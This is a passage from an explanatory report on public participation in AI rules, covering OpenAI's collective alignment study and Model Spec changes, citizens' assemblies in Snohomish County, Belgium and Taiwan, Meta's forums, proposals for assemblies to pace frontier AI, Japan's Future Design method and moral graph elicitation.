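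Suppose a participant ranks the four replies B, A, C, D and the model ranks them A, B, C, D. The rankings differ only on the order of A and B, so they agree on five of the six pairs of replies, or 83%. If OpenAI counted pairs this way, as it did in the follow-up, 80% agreement means that a typical participant differed from the model by about one swap per request. Two random rankings would agree on half of the pairs on average, so 80% is good but less impressive than it would be if chance agreement were zero.

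It's also unclear how much of the agreement was with the Model Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it may have put the popular reply first regardless of the rules. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the replies without the Model Spec. If agreement stayed close to 80%, we could learn little from the figure about whether the public supports the rules.

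An average across the crowd can hide a lot of disagreement as well. After cleaning the data, Hitzig and colleagues had 986 requests, each with views from about 17 people. That is too few to compare countries on any one request, since even a random sample of 17 has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. They used the participants' ratings to score new replies and tested the scores on 982 people, most of whom had taken part before. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, but they predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. (The new replies were all versions of one original, which made the test harder.)

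One of the requests was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One participant wanted the reply to leave out moral and religious commentary, while another wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The researchers also prepared a short version of the data with up to four compatible criteria per request. For this request, its criteria are a neutral tone, factual advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, so neither participant's wish appears. Like the Polis score, the short version is limited to what people can agree on, which leaves out the disagreement a rule-writer would most need to settle.

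### Two ways of drafting a change

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals for new rules.

In the automated method, a reasoning model examined cases where participants and the ranking model disagreed, and proposed changes to the Model Spec. The ranking model then ranked the replies again under the new wording, and the system kept the proposals that brought the rankings closer to those of the participants. One version read large batches of conversations and another read one at a time, and both produced largely the same proposals.

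In the other method, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes by hand. A reasoning model then checked whether people's written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or were irrelevant to it.

The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, they worked out that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect hint of suicide. But no researcher can read comments from a million people, so OpenAI expects the automated method to matter more as its studies grow.

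A more basic weakness of the automated method is that people took part only when they ranked the replies. One AI model wrote the requests and replies, a second interpreted the rules, and a third drafted changes to the rules, which OpenAI then tested on the second model. A new wording could pass because it suits the way that model interprets rules, and OpenAI admits that the results can change with the model it uses. It also concedes that this much automation may weaken the legitimacy it hoped to gain, because people find the automated parts harder to understand.

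Neither method involved going back to the participants. Someone who ranked a frank reply about a politician above an evasive one did not necessarily endorse a general rule about political content. OpenAI could have tested this most directly by asking participants whether they supported the final proposals, but it did not. The Danish-led CIVISTI project, by contrast, brought its citizens' panels back to check how experts had used their visions.

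### Which changes did OpenAI adopt?

OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against the company's safety policy, other planned changes and practical limits, such as whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends. OpenAI distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where the Model Spec was already meant to say what participants wanted but was badly worded. It warned that it was less likely to change rules near the top of its hierarchy of rules.

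OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), two summaries of OpenAI's announcement, report the best-documented outcomes and agree with each other.

| What many participants favoured | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political writing for a broad audience, on any subject | Adopted as a clarification | The old wording was unclear |
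| More political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | More research and safeguards needed |

The adopted change was a modest clarification that left OpenAI's position the same. The old rule already allowed general persuasive political content, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. Under the new rule, this explicitly includes content for a broad or unspecified audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. A user who wants a speech in favour of an unpopular senator can now point to a clear rule.

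Other changes may have come from the study. In one example in the October 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should help criticise "conversion therapy" as unscientific. Participants had disagreed with the earlier rules on criticism of pseudoscience, among other areas. Under the same spec, the assistant should also respond with care when someone hints at suicide, for instance by mentioning a lost job and unpaid rent and then asking where to buy rope. Both changes fit the study's findings, but OpenAI was also under pressure over how ChatGPT treated users in distress, so it might have written the second rule anyway.

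OpenAI did not publish how many proposals it considered, so nobody can calculate an implementation rate. Still, the three known outcomes resemble the cherry-picking that Font and colleagues found in Spanish towns. The political clarification required almost nothing of the company and changed no policy, whereas the other two proposals would have carried real risks for it.

The outcome of the erotica proposal is the most informative of the three. Users and developers had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since the first Model Spec in May 2024, so OpenAI already knew of the demand when participants supported the proposal, and it was inclined to agree. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT, although that month's Model Spec still barred erotica in most contexts. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's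 *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes the reversal to objections from these three groups. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI said it first wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment.

The decision may well have been right, but people outside the study stopped something that both the chief executive and a large share of the participants had wanted.

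### Did public input shape the rules of 2026?

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) reports that the company has made many changes to the Spec because of public feedback, which it gathered through forms, published criticism and efforts to collect "democratic inputs". It lists public feedback as one of four regular sources of revisions, alongside problems that staff notice, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI also says it is investing in collective alignment.

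The claim is plausible, but it mixes very different kinds of influence. A programmer who complains that a rule is ambiguous and a panel of 1,000 people who want a different rule both give public feedback. OpenAI does not say how many changes came from each, so an outsider can trace the political clarification to the 2025 study but can trace very little else.

The 2026 document explains more clearly who decides what goes into the Model Spec. Any employee can comment on it or propose a change, dozens have written parts of it, and representatives of several departments approve the final version, but members of the public have no formal role.

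Even an adopted rule may take a while to reach users. OpenAI says the Model Spec is a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models, and that training can fail to produce the behaviour it wants. Showing that a participant's view had changed a chatbot would require finding the proposal, the new rule and a difference in the model's answers. In March 2026, OpenAI released tests that measure how well its models follow each part of the Model Spec, which should make such a difference easier to find.

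At Anthropic, the link to the public became weaker. In January 2026 the company replaced its list of short principles with a long document that explains to Claude how it should think and why. Anthropic's announcement of the new constitution mentioned feedback from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology, and from earlier Claude models, but no public vote or survey. The new form is also harder to combine with a method like Polis, because people can't vote on an argument whose paragraphs depend on each other as easily as they can vote on 75 separate sentences.

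### Should the company have the final word?

In both exercises the company chose the question, processed the answers and decided what to adopt, so it controlled most of the points at which an organiser can capture a deliberation. Critics can fairly object that this is market research presented as democracy. OpenAI replies that its participants could not see some of the most serious risks. They judged one conversation at a time and did not have to weigh principles against each other, for example allowing erotica against keeping children safe.

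OpenAI's refusal to allow more tailored political content best supports this reply. If a user asks for a leaflet about school funding aimed at young fathers in one town, a participant who ranks four versions of it has no reason to prefer a refusal. But a campaign could make 50,000 requests like this one and promise something different to every kind of voter, and nobody would see enough of the leaflets to notice the contradictions. The harm comes from the number of messages, which a participant can't see in a single leaflet. OpenAI also applies the restriction to paying customers. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* forbid campaigns to produce individualised messages for distribution, even if a person checks each one first. Because OpenAI gives up business for this rule, it probably believes at least some of its reasons for it.

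The sample also left out most countries, which is another reason not to make its answers binding.

A company can use the argument from hidden risks to refuse almost anything, and outsiders often cannot check it because the company holds the data on misuse. The company also has motives besides safety. One of the three goals in the Model Spec is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, and a rule written to avoid bad publicity can look just like one written to prevent injuries.

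Unlike ministers who reject an assembly's advice, OpenAI's managers do not answer to voters. Users can put some pressure on the company by switching to another chatbot. People who never use ChatGPT but receive political messages written with it don't have that option. On erotica, investors seem to have had more influence than either group.

A company could keep a veto for safety and still give the public a real decision. It could publish several rules it considers safe enough and promise in advance to adopt whichever one the participants prefer. Participatory budgeting works in much the same way. This approach would suit the question of how a chatbot should respond when asked for its opinion on abortion, because no safety argument clearly favours one of the usual answers.

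When the risks are hard to see, OpenAI could explain them and ask again. If most participants no longer wanted tailored political messages after reading about mass targeting, the refusal would have public support, and those who still wanted the messages would be much harder to dismiss. Meta's Community Forums had already given members of the public briefing materials and time for discussion. OpenAI could also have shown its draft rules, and its reasons for rejecting others, to the 685 participants who came back to rank new replies for the follow-up study.

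## What have public assemblies and forums on AI asked for, and who has acted?

Public bodies have also asked people about AI, and unlike companies, some of them can turn the answers into law. Participants have mostly asked for safeguards, such as disclosure, audits and human control, and have said less about what they want AI to achieve. Few authorities have acted on the answers. Taiwan has the best claim to have done so, though participants may have influenced its law less than its former digital minister suggests.

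| | Snohomish County, 2026 | Belgium, 2024 | Taiwan, 2024 | Meta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | County council, with money from five foundations | Belgian government | Ministry of Digital Affairs | Meta, with Stanford University |
| Recruitment | Lottery after 15,000 letters | Lottery | Selection after 200,000 text messages | Samples in four countries |
| Numbers | 40 selected, 29 finished | 60 | 447 | 1,545 |
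| Main requests | Disclosure, audits, human final decisions | AI that helps workers without replacing them | Responsibility and fines for large platforms | Chatbots may remember users who know about it |
| Reply | Council received the report, no new rule known | Public handover, no formal reply known | Talks with AI companies, then a law on online fraud | No product change known |

### The civic assembly in Snohomish County

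Snohomish County, just north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents. It is the largest place in the United States to have held a civic assembly, the usual American name for a citizens' assembly, and the first in the country to hold one on AI. County council members Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, promoted the idea. The council approved it 3–1 in July 2025, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper. In late August, the public broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS reported that officials in nearby cities were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and write speeches and policy documents. The organisers credit those reports with starting the assembly, but since the vote came first, the reports more likely strengthened the case for making AI its subject.

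Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, organised the assembly. According to the League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, it posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and used software to select 40 people who matched the county's population. Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* adds that staff hand-delivered about 250 more invitations to social services to reach people without a permanent address. Members received $500 for about 40 hours' work, and the organisers provided childcare.

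Of the 40 people selected, 32 came on the first day and 29 took part to the end, though New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the announcement of a later event about the assembly, gives the number who deliberated as 40. It is unclear whether the 11 who missed the final vote differed from those who stayed. The published selection criteria included age, gender, race and place of residence, but not opinions about AI. One member told reporters that she had joined because she was "very against AI", and another, a software engineer, because he wanted the county to make the most of it. People with such strong reasons to come may have been overrepresented.

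KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the fullest account of the three weekends, held from early May to early June 2026. Members first heard from academics, company executives and a former prime minister of Norway. They also saw a list of AI tools the county already used, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates and a program that suggests questions to emergency call operators. Some were surprised, and one asked why they were there if the county was already using AI. On the second weekend they acted out scenes, such as a caller having a heart attack and trying to get help from an automated operator that was slow to understand. Then they drafted proposals, pinned them to the walls and commented on one another's with sticky notes.

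One group wanted the county to stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time. Others thought 5% would be a better limit. Neither limit suits every task, because a 10% error rate would be a nuisance in a program that forwards emails to departments but could kill people in one that assesses emergency calls. The assembly also approved a more flexible rule, under which the county would classify each system by risk and audit the riskier ones on a different schedule.

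On the last weekend, members voted anonymously on their phones, and a proposal needed 80% support to pass. They approved 35 of more than 50. The final report also included proposals with between 50% and 80%, described as having "broad support". One proposal was that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job, which was probably the most contentious question the assembly considered. It got 79%, which would be 23 of the 24 votes needed if all 29 members voted.

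*Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) describes an assembly whose only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. Members also wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and automated phone and chat systems to identify themselves at once. They said humans should always make the final decision. If an algorithm's output harms a resident, they wanted an employee to check it by hand and offer a way to appeal. They also asked for legal recourse for residents whose data the county leaks, a published data safety plan, and a board of independent experts, residents and staff to provide oversight after the assembly ends.

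The organisers limited the assembly to the county's own use of AI, which frustrated members who worried about the environmental effects of data centres. Facilitators told them to return to the subject, so some members wrote environmental proposals in their own time, which the organisers eventually agreed to print as an appendix. Jillian Youngblood, the head of Civic Genius, said facilitators had to focus on matters the county controls directly. But the county does control where companies may build. Less than three weeks after the assembly's final vote, the county council halted new data centres for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The assembly had not yet presented its report, so it probably did not cause this decision, but the council was ready to act on the subject these members had wanted to discuss.

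The county executive, who runs the departments, kept county employees from speaking to the assembly in order to protect the assembly's independence, although Nehring had recommended sending IT staff. This prevented staff from steering the members, but it also meant that members had to write rules for people they could not question. They did hear from the head of Civic Marketplace, a company that works with local governments on purchasing, and from a city councillor employed by Dell. Civic Marketplace also supported Greene Barrett's article, which is full of praise for the assembly. The recommendations don't appear to favor vendors, since they include audits and appeals.

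The council had agreed in advance to receive and respond to the recommendations, and HeraldNet wrote in an editorial that it expected the council to explain which ones it would implement and why. Members presented their report on 8 July. A few days later, Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council had recognised their work. As of early December, no law or policy is known to have adopted any of the 35 recommendations, though five months is a short time for a county to write one. Mead said beforehand that he would be disappointed if the council just filed the recommendations away, but he also warned that it probably could not adopt them all. Many would cost little and do not conflict with anything the council wants, so the Spanish evidence suggests they have a better chance of adoption than most.

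### Belgium's panel on AI

During its presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024, Belgium asked 60 Belgians, chosen by lot, how AI should develop in Europe. They met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April. The organisers asked for something broader than the Snohomish assembly produced. Missions Publiques, the consultancy that helped to run the panel, reports in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that the panel described what was and was not desirable in AI instead of writing a list of recommendations.

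The panel produced nine "key messages", published in the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The first was that AI should help people at work without replacing them. The panel wanted the time AI saves to go towards better work and more free time. For example, it said AI could take over paperwork for teachers and nurses so that they had longer with students and patients. It worried that governments would instead raise the retirement age because work had become easier, and that social security would run short of money if fewer people had jobs. It suggested a tax on robots as one way to pay for retraining. Other messages covered education, scientific research, deepfakes and the power of a few mostly non-European companies.

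The panel met too late to influence the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Negotiators had agreed the text before the panel's first weekend, and the European Parliament approved it between the first and second weekends. National governments gave their final approval on 21 May. The panel's results went to politicians, companies and a foundation on 25 May, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). According to an announcement on the Belgian Press Club website, EU policy did not sufficiently reflect the panel's concerns about deepfakes and the environment.

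Petit and Oleart (2026), two researchers who observed the panel, are harsher. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they argue that the panel built support for policies that large technology companies had already shaped. They use "citizenwashing" to mean creating the illusion that an authority acts on behalf of a representative group of people when it never seriously considers their views. They point out that the panel's results largely matched the EU's existing plans to invest in new technology and work with private companies.

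The panel's report only partly fits this. It called monopolies in AI unsustainable and a danger to democracy, and it asked whether Europe's economic model was still viable. Technology companies would not have wanted to hear this. However, part of its answer to foreign monopolies was large investments in European AI, which was already EU policy. Participants may have reached that view independently, since it is a natural response to dependence on American companies. To find out, the organisers would have had to give some groups a speaker who opposed the investment.

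The panel asked for a follow-up and complained that the Belgian media had shown little interest. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event* reports that Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, called at the closing event for AI to "leave no one behind". The panel had used the same phrase to demand a right of access to AI across Europe, but Šuica's remark did not commit the Commission to such a right.

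French-speaking Switzerland held a similar exercise in November 2025. Forty citizens wrote 20 proposals, and the organisers also surveyed 734 residents, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Deliberative polls in Taiwan and at Meta

A deliberative poll asks a sample of people the same questions before and after they read briefing material and discuss it in small groups. The organisers write the questions, so participants do not set the agenda. For this reason, Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, criticises the method as an interactive survey that gives citizens no chance to write proposals together. However, it measures changes in opinion more precisely than the Snohomish and Belgian exercises could.

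Taiwan used the method on 23 March 2024, when fake advertisements using celebrities' faces were luring people into investment scams. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 447 people met online to discuss what to do about false information and deepfakes. One question was whether large platforms should regulate themselves more strictly. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and then chose a group that was statistically the same as the population. But according to Participedia, 12 of the 44 discussion groups consisted of people who worked in digital fields. If the groups were similar in size, these people were more than a quarter of the participants, well above their likely share of the population.

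Both before and after the discussion, participants wanted platforms to take responsibility. *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, a Scrapbox page of notes quoting the ministry's results, gives two of the figures.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms should have the main responsibility for reliable information | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms that damage it through AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |

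Support fell slightly in both cases. Among the 436 people who completed both surveys, the second drop equals about 19 people. Perhaps the discussion made some of them consider how hard enforcement would be. Still, a government that wanted to fine platforms could say that support remained after an afternoon of counterarguments.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs planned a meeting for late April with the companies and others affected. The ministry reported that foreign AI companies presented tools such as invisible watermarks at the meeting, and said it would keep urging platforms to identify AI content. This was much weaker than the fines participants had earlier supported.

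Taiwan's legislature passed its law against online fraud in July 2024, nearly four months after the assembly. Tang says the participants' ideas became law within two months, which may refer to the draft the cabinet approved in May. The law makes large platforms disclose who paid for an advertisement and penalises those that don't. But the scams were already a national scandal, and the government was under pressure to act regardless of what the assembly's 447 participants thought. The assembly may have affected the contents of the law and made it easier for politicians to defend. Tang also says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. If the official figures are right, the fall is evidence that the law worked, but we can learn little from it about the assembly's part.

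Meta, the owner of Facebook, has run deliberative polls with the same Stanford lab under the name Community Forums. The first on generative AI, in October 2023, involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, a majority in each country thought AI had had a positive effect. Most participants were willing to let chatbots behave like humans and use past conversations to improve their replies, as long as users knew.

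These answers are not known to have changed any product. Meta later gave its assistant a memory of past conversations, but competitors were adding the same feature, and Meta had an obvious commercial reason to want it. In December 2025 Meta also began using people's conversations with its AI to choose their advertisements in most countries. Participants who accepted the use of old conversations to improve replies did not thereby accept their use for advertising. Permission for one use can easily be treated as permission for another, so forums need to publish the exact question with their results.

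The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on the 2023 experiment, has run a series of Global Dialogues since 2024. In each round, about 1,000 people in dozens of countries answer questions about AI, including which futures they hope for and which they fear. They answer some questions in their own words and vote on other people's answers. Repeating the dialogues lets the project follow changes in opinion, which a single assembly cannot do. But participants take part online, without the weekends of learning that an assembly provides, and no government or company has committed to responding.

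### Do people ask for ends or for safeguards?

Press accounts and the organisers' publications describe ten distinct recommendations that the Snohomish assembly approved. Eight are safeguards: two kinds of disclosure, human final decisions, human checks with a right of appeal, legal recourse for leaks, audits, a data safety plan and the oversight board. The other two, on considering the budget and on using AI only where it is the best solution, concern whether a tool is worth having. None is about what the county should use AI to achieve. These ten are not a random selection of the 35, but a summary by theme in Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* gives the same impression. Its seven themes, which include staff training and pilot projects, are all about using AI carefully.

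The Belgian messages are more evenly divided. Four are mainly about ends: work that still has a place for people, a fair economy, scientific progress and Europe's position in the world. Four are mainly about protection: education, deepfakes, international agreements and human control. The environment message asks for both AI that helps solve environmental problems and limits on AI's own footprint. The two Taiwanese proposals described above with published figures are safeguards. Of these 21 requests, 14 are about safeguards, four are about ends, and three are mixed or neither. Someone else might well class education as an end, but safeguards would still be the largest group.

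These requests don't show that people care more about safeguards than about ends, because only the Belgian organisers asked for a vision, and all four requests about ends came from their panel. The Snohomish assembly had to answer how the county should use AI, and Taiwan's participants discussed how to deal with false information. Safeguards are also easier to agree on. Someone who hates AI and someone who uses it every day can both support a rule that a chatbot must identify itself, and an 80% threshold favours such rules. The Snohomish members fell just short of that threshold when they considered a question about ends, whether AI may replace the county's workers.

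People often ask for a safeguard without saying what they want it to protect. Members wanted a human to answer emergency calls partly because they expected AI to make mistakes. If AI stopped making mistakes, some would be happy to let it answer, while others would still want to hear a person. Requiring humans to decide satisfies both groups for now, but it doesn't show how many people are in each.

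### Should an assembly set the pace of frontier AI?

In 2026 several groups called for assemblies to have a larger role, including a parliamentary committee in Ireland, where assemblies have already led to changes in the law. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants local assemblies and a global deliberation to become part of international AI governance. In July it launched a white paper and held events in Geneva, around the UN's dialogue on AI governance, and then published recommendations for the next dialogue. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and Missions Publiques, the consultancy that helped to run the Belgian panel. Some of the campaign's members would gain work if it succeeded, though this does not make it wrong. Petit and Oleart argue that lobbying by firms that organise assemblies has helped to spread them.

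In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the development of the most powerful models should be paced. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang argue that the companies could not simply agree to slow down, because each fears that a rival will continue, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

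Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose two AI companies can either pace themselves or race, with these invented payoffs:

| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If a company gets 4 when it and its rival both pace, 0 when it paces alone, and 3 when it races, it should pace only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to pace. Raising its confidence from 60% to 90% should therefore lead it to switch from racing to pacing, without any threat. Landemore and Tang think raising confidence this way requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Both companies have promised outside evaluators deep access to their systems, but evaluators whom the companies engage, and who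 apply the companies' own risk limits, cannot reassure a rival government. A citizens' assembly that reflects the world's diversity and is independent of companies and governments could be more credible.

The argument depends on the payoff of 3 in the lower left of the table. If a company or government instead expects to gain 5 by racing while its rival paces, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance about the rival can't change that choice. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including the leader. The outcome depends on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing believe this, and an assembly could influence that only by persuading them or their voters.

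Critics also doubt that a few hundred people chosen by lot have any right to decide for everyone else. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, calls such assemblies a shortcut that asks the rest of the public to defer blindly: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." The objection is weaker against an assembly that advises or acts as a witness than against one with binding powers. At present, a handful of executives set the pace, and nobody outside their companies elected them either. But a global assembly would need members from China, and the Chinese government could decide who is allowed to accept an invitation, so American officials might distrust the assembly as much as they distrust China.

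Speed is a more practical difficulty. In Snohomish County, almost exactly a year passed between the council's vote and the final report, and AI companies replace their models several times in that time. A standing assembly would avoid the months of fundraising and recruitment, and could meet within weeks of a warning from evaluators. It could also decide in advance what should trigger a pause. For example, members could decide in January how much risk they would accept from a model that can get around its safeguards, and evaluators could apply that limit to models that appear in June. However, lobbyists would have more time to try to influence a standing assembly, so it should replace some members regularly.

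Enforcement is the hardest part. An assembly has no inspectors or courts, and the EU's experience with treaty change suggests that even a well-organised global panel could do little against governments that disagreed with it. Landemore and Tang answer that a stag hunt needs assurance, not coercion. This is reasonable for a company that wants to slow down but fears doing so alone, but it doesn't help with a company that does not want to slow down. To restrain that company, an assembly would need a government to write its limits into law, or customers and investors who would punish the company for breaking them. The most useful first step would be for companies that have promised to give evaluators access to promise also to pause if a model exceeds a limit the assembly set, so that a broken promise would at least be visible.

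### Has AI become too prominent to ignore?

The Belgian panel's complaint about the media would be less likely in the United States in late 2026. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) reports that popular demand for AI regulation had surged in the preceding months. In the November elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills blamed on data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong legislation had become much more likely.

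This solves only part of the problem. Politicians who now fear voters' anger about AI can still ignore an assembly without angering them, because most voters have never heard of one. Snohomish County's council acted on data centres before the assembly delivered its report. Frazier also notes that it is still unclear what kind of regulation people want and from whom. Assemblies can help answer that, since "do something about AI" gives legislators little guidance, but lobbyists and party strategists will also offer answers.

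Political prominence may make deliberation about AI harder. Nehring chose AI partly because it was less polarising than other subjects, and Youngblood found that assembly members did not divide along party lines because the parties had not taken clear positions. If the 2026 campaigns lead Democrats and Republicans to adopt opposing AI policies, members of the next assembly may arrive already knowing which position their party expects them to take.

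## How much do the answers depend on how people are asked?

The Belgian panel and the Snohomish assembly answered different questions about AI, but they also met in different countries two years apart, so comparing them can't show how much the question mattered. Experiments can show more because researchers can change one part of a method and compare the results. Researchers have asked people to speak as a later generation, judge which of two values is wiser, react to a text that AI drafted for their group, and divide a fixed budget.

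### Speaking for the people of 2060

In 2015 the Japanese government asked local authorities for visions of 2060. In response, Yahaba, a commuter town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan, tried Future Design, a method the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and others had begun to develop a few years earlier. Some groups of residents discussed the town's future as themselves, while others imagined that they had travelled to 2060 without ageing and discussed the town from there. The second set wore happi coats, a kind of festival jacket, to help them stay in role.

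*Future design* (Saijo, 2025) reports that over six months of discussions, the ordinary groups mostly projected current problems forward and worried, for example, that the town would have too few nursing homes. The future groups were more inventive. They proposed a nature park on Mount Nansho in honour of the author Kenji Miyazawa, who had climbed it and found the idea for a famous story there. But the people of 2060 might not prefer a park to a place in a nursing home.

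A later session on the water supply is more persuasive, because the same residents proposed higher water rates, and people seldom ask to pay more now so that others will have sound pipes later. The town then introduced the higher rates. But Saijo reports no comparison group for this session, and residents answering as themselves might have reached the same conclusion after studying the state of the pipes.

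In early 2017 researchers and town staff tried a version in which everyone took both roles. Twenty-six residents met three times to discuss public housing and other public buildings. They spoke as themselves in the first session, as residents of 2050 in the second, and from a standpoint of their choice in the third. After each session they rated the town's problems on a scale from 1 to 5. Between the first and second sessions, the average rating for welfare fell from 4.62 to 4.39, while the rating for population rose from 4.00 to 4.48 and the rating for the town's finances rose from 4.23 to 4.43. One would expect this shift if the role-play worked, because each generation passes population decline and debt on to the next. By the third session, participants also agreed more strongly that people living today were responsible for the issues under discussion.

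These changes are small, and only 20 of the 26 people answered the last questionnaire. Everyone took the roles in the same order, and no group spoke as themselves throughout, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the town for several weeks. The organisers had also told participants to advocate for the interests of the people of 2050, so those who did may only have been following instructions. Osaka University concludes, more hopefully, that many participants learned to hold both standpoints at once.

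Yahaba used the method repeatedly. In 2018 the mayor declared the town a "Future Design Town" and set up an office for long-term strategy. In 2019 residents used the method to help write the town's main administrative plan. Few of the exercises in Europe or America had such strong support from a local leader.

### Does the role work elsewhere?

The best-known laboratory test uses a game in which each group of three people stands for one generation. For example, option A pays the group $36 and option B pays $27. Choosing A reduces the next group's options to $27 and $18, while choosing B keeps them at $36 and $27. In the original experiment, 28% of ordinary groups chose B, the sustainable option, compared with 60% of groups in which one member had to speak for future generations.

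The same change had no effect in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where about 30% of groups chose B with or without an imaginary future person. The researchers then had all three members start by saying what the next generation would want from them, and decide as themselves only afterwards. More than 80% of groups now chose B. In Nepal, researchers told participants that their reasons would go on record for later generations, and the share of sustainable choices rose from 64% to 85% although nobody played a role. An organiser could copy the Nepalese method very cheaply. (Two other ideas failed in laboratory tests, according to Saijo. One gives parents extra votes on behalf of their children, and the other has people decide without knowing what position they will have in society.)

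*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey in Taiwan with 950 valid responses, which came closer to a vote on taxes than a game for small sums does. A random half of the respondents first answered five open questions about the lives of future people and imagined being among them. All respondents then compared four carbon taxes with Taiwan's existing scheme, which guarantees producers of renewable power a fixed price. Imagining the future raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11%, and the effect was not limited to environmentalists.

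Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Yahaba sessions, but the respondents did not have to pay the tax they chose. Kuo and colleagues also cite a study in which imagining future generations did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations. In research they cite from Bangladesh, it influenced villagers much more than city dwellers. Saijo, who has reason to promote the method, accepts that it may not work as well outside Japan and that its long-term effects need more research.

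Future Design therefore seems to make many people give more weight to later generations, at least during the exercise. It can't show what those generations will want, because residents in happi coats know no more about 2060 than their neighbours do, and may guess as badly as some participants in Hawaii 2000 did. The role does ensure that someone argues for people who are absent.

### Which value is wiser?

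People asked to speak for 2060 can still produce a vision that nobody could oppose. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to get more exact answers in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They complained that the statements in Collective Constitutional AI included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people who vote for the second statement may have opposite ideas of what is right.

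They define a value as a criterion that people use in making choices and that matters to them for its own sake. Suppose you want a restaurant where you can catch up with an old friend. It has to be open, and you would like it to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects what you care about in a friendship, while the opening hours are just a practical condition.

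Their method, moral graph elicitation, was one of the projects that OpenAI funded in 2023. It works like this:

1. A participant reads a request to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do.
2. Another chatbot interviews the participant about what matters in answering her.
3. The chatbot writes the result on a "values card". One participant might want to encourage the girl to make her own choice without pushing any agenda. Another might want to help her find people with more life experience.
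4. Participants see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in this situation.
5. Software combines the judgements into a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each value to those that participants consider wiser.

The arrows give the values an order of priority, which the public's constitution at Anthropic lacked. A Polis vote can show that most people like both values in step 3, but the graph shows which should come first when this girl asks. A different value might come first when a parent asks how to handle disobedient children.

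Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive requests. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if other participants did not judge their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked highest. Nobody had told the other participants to treat these women as experts.

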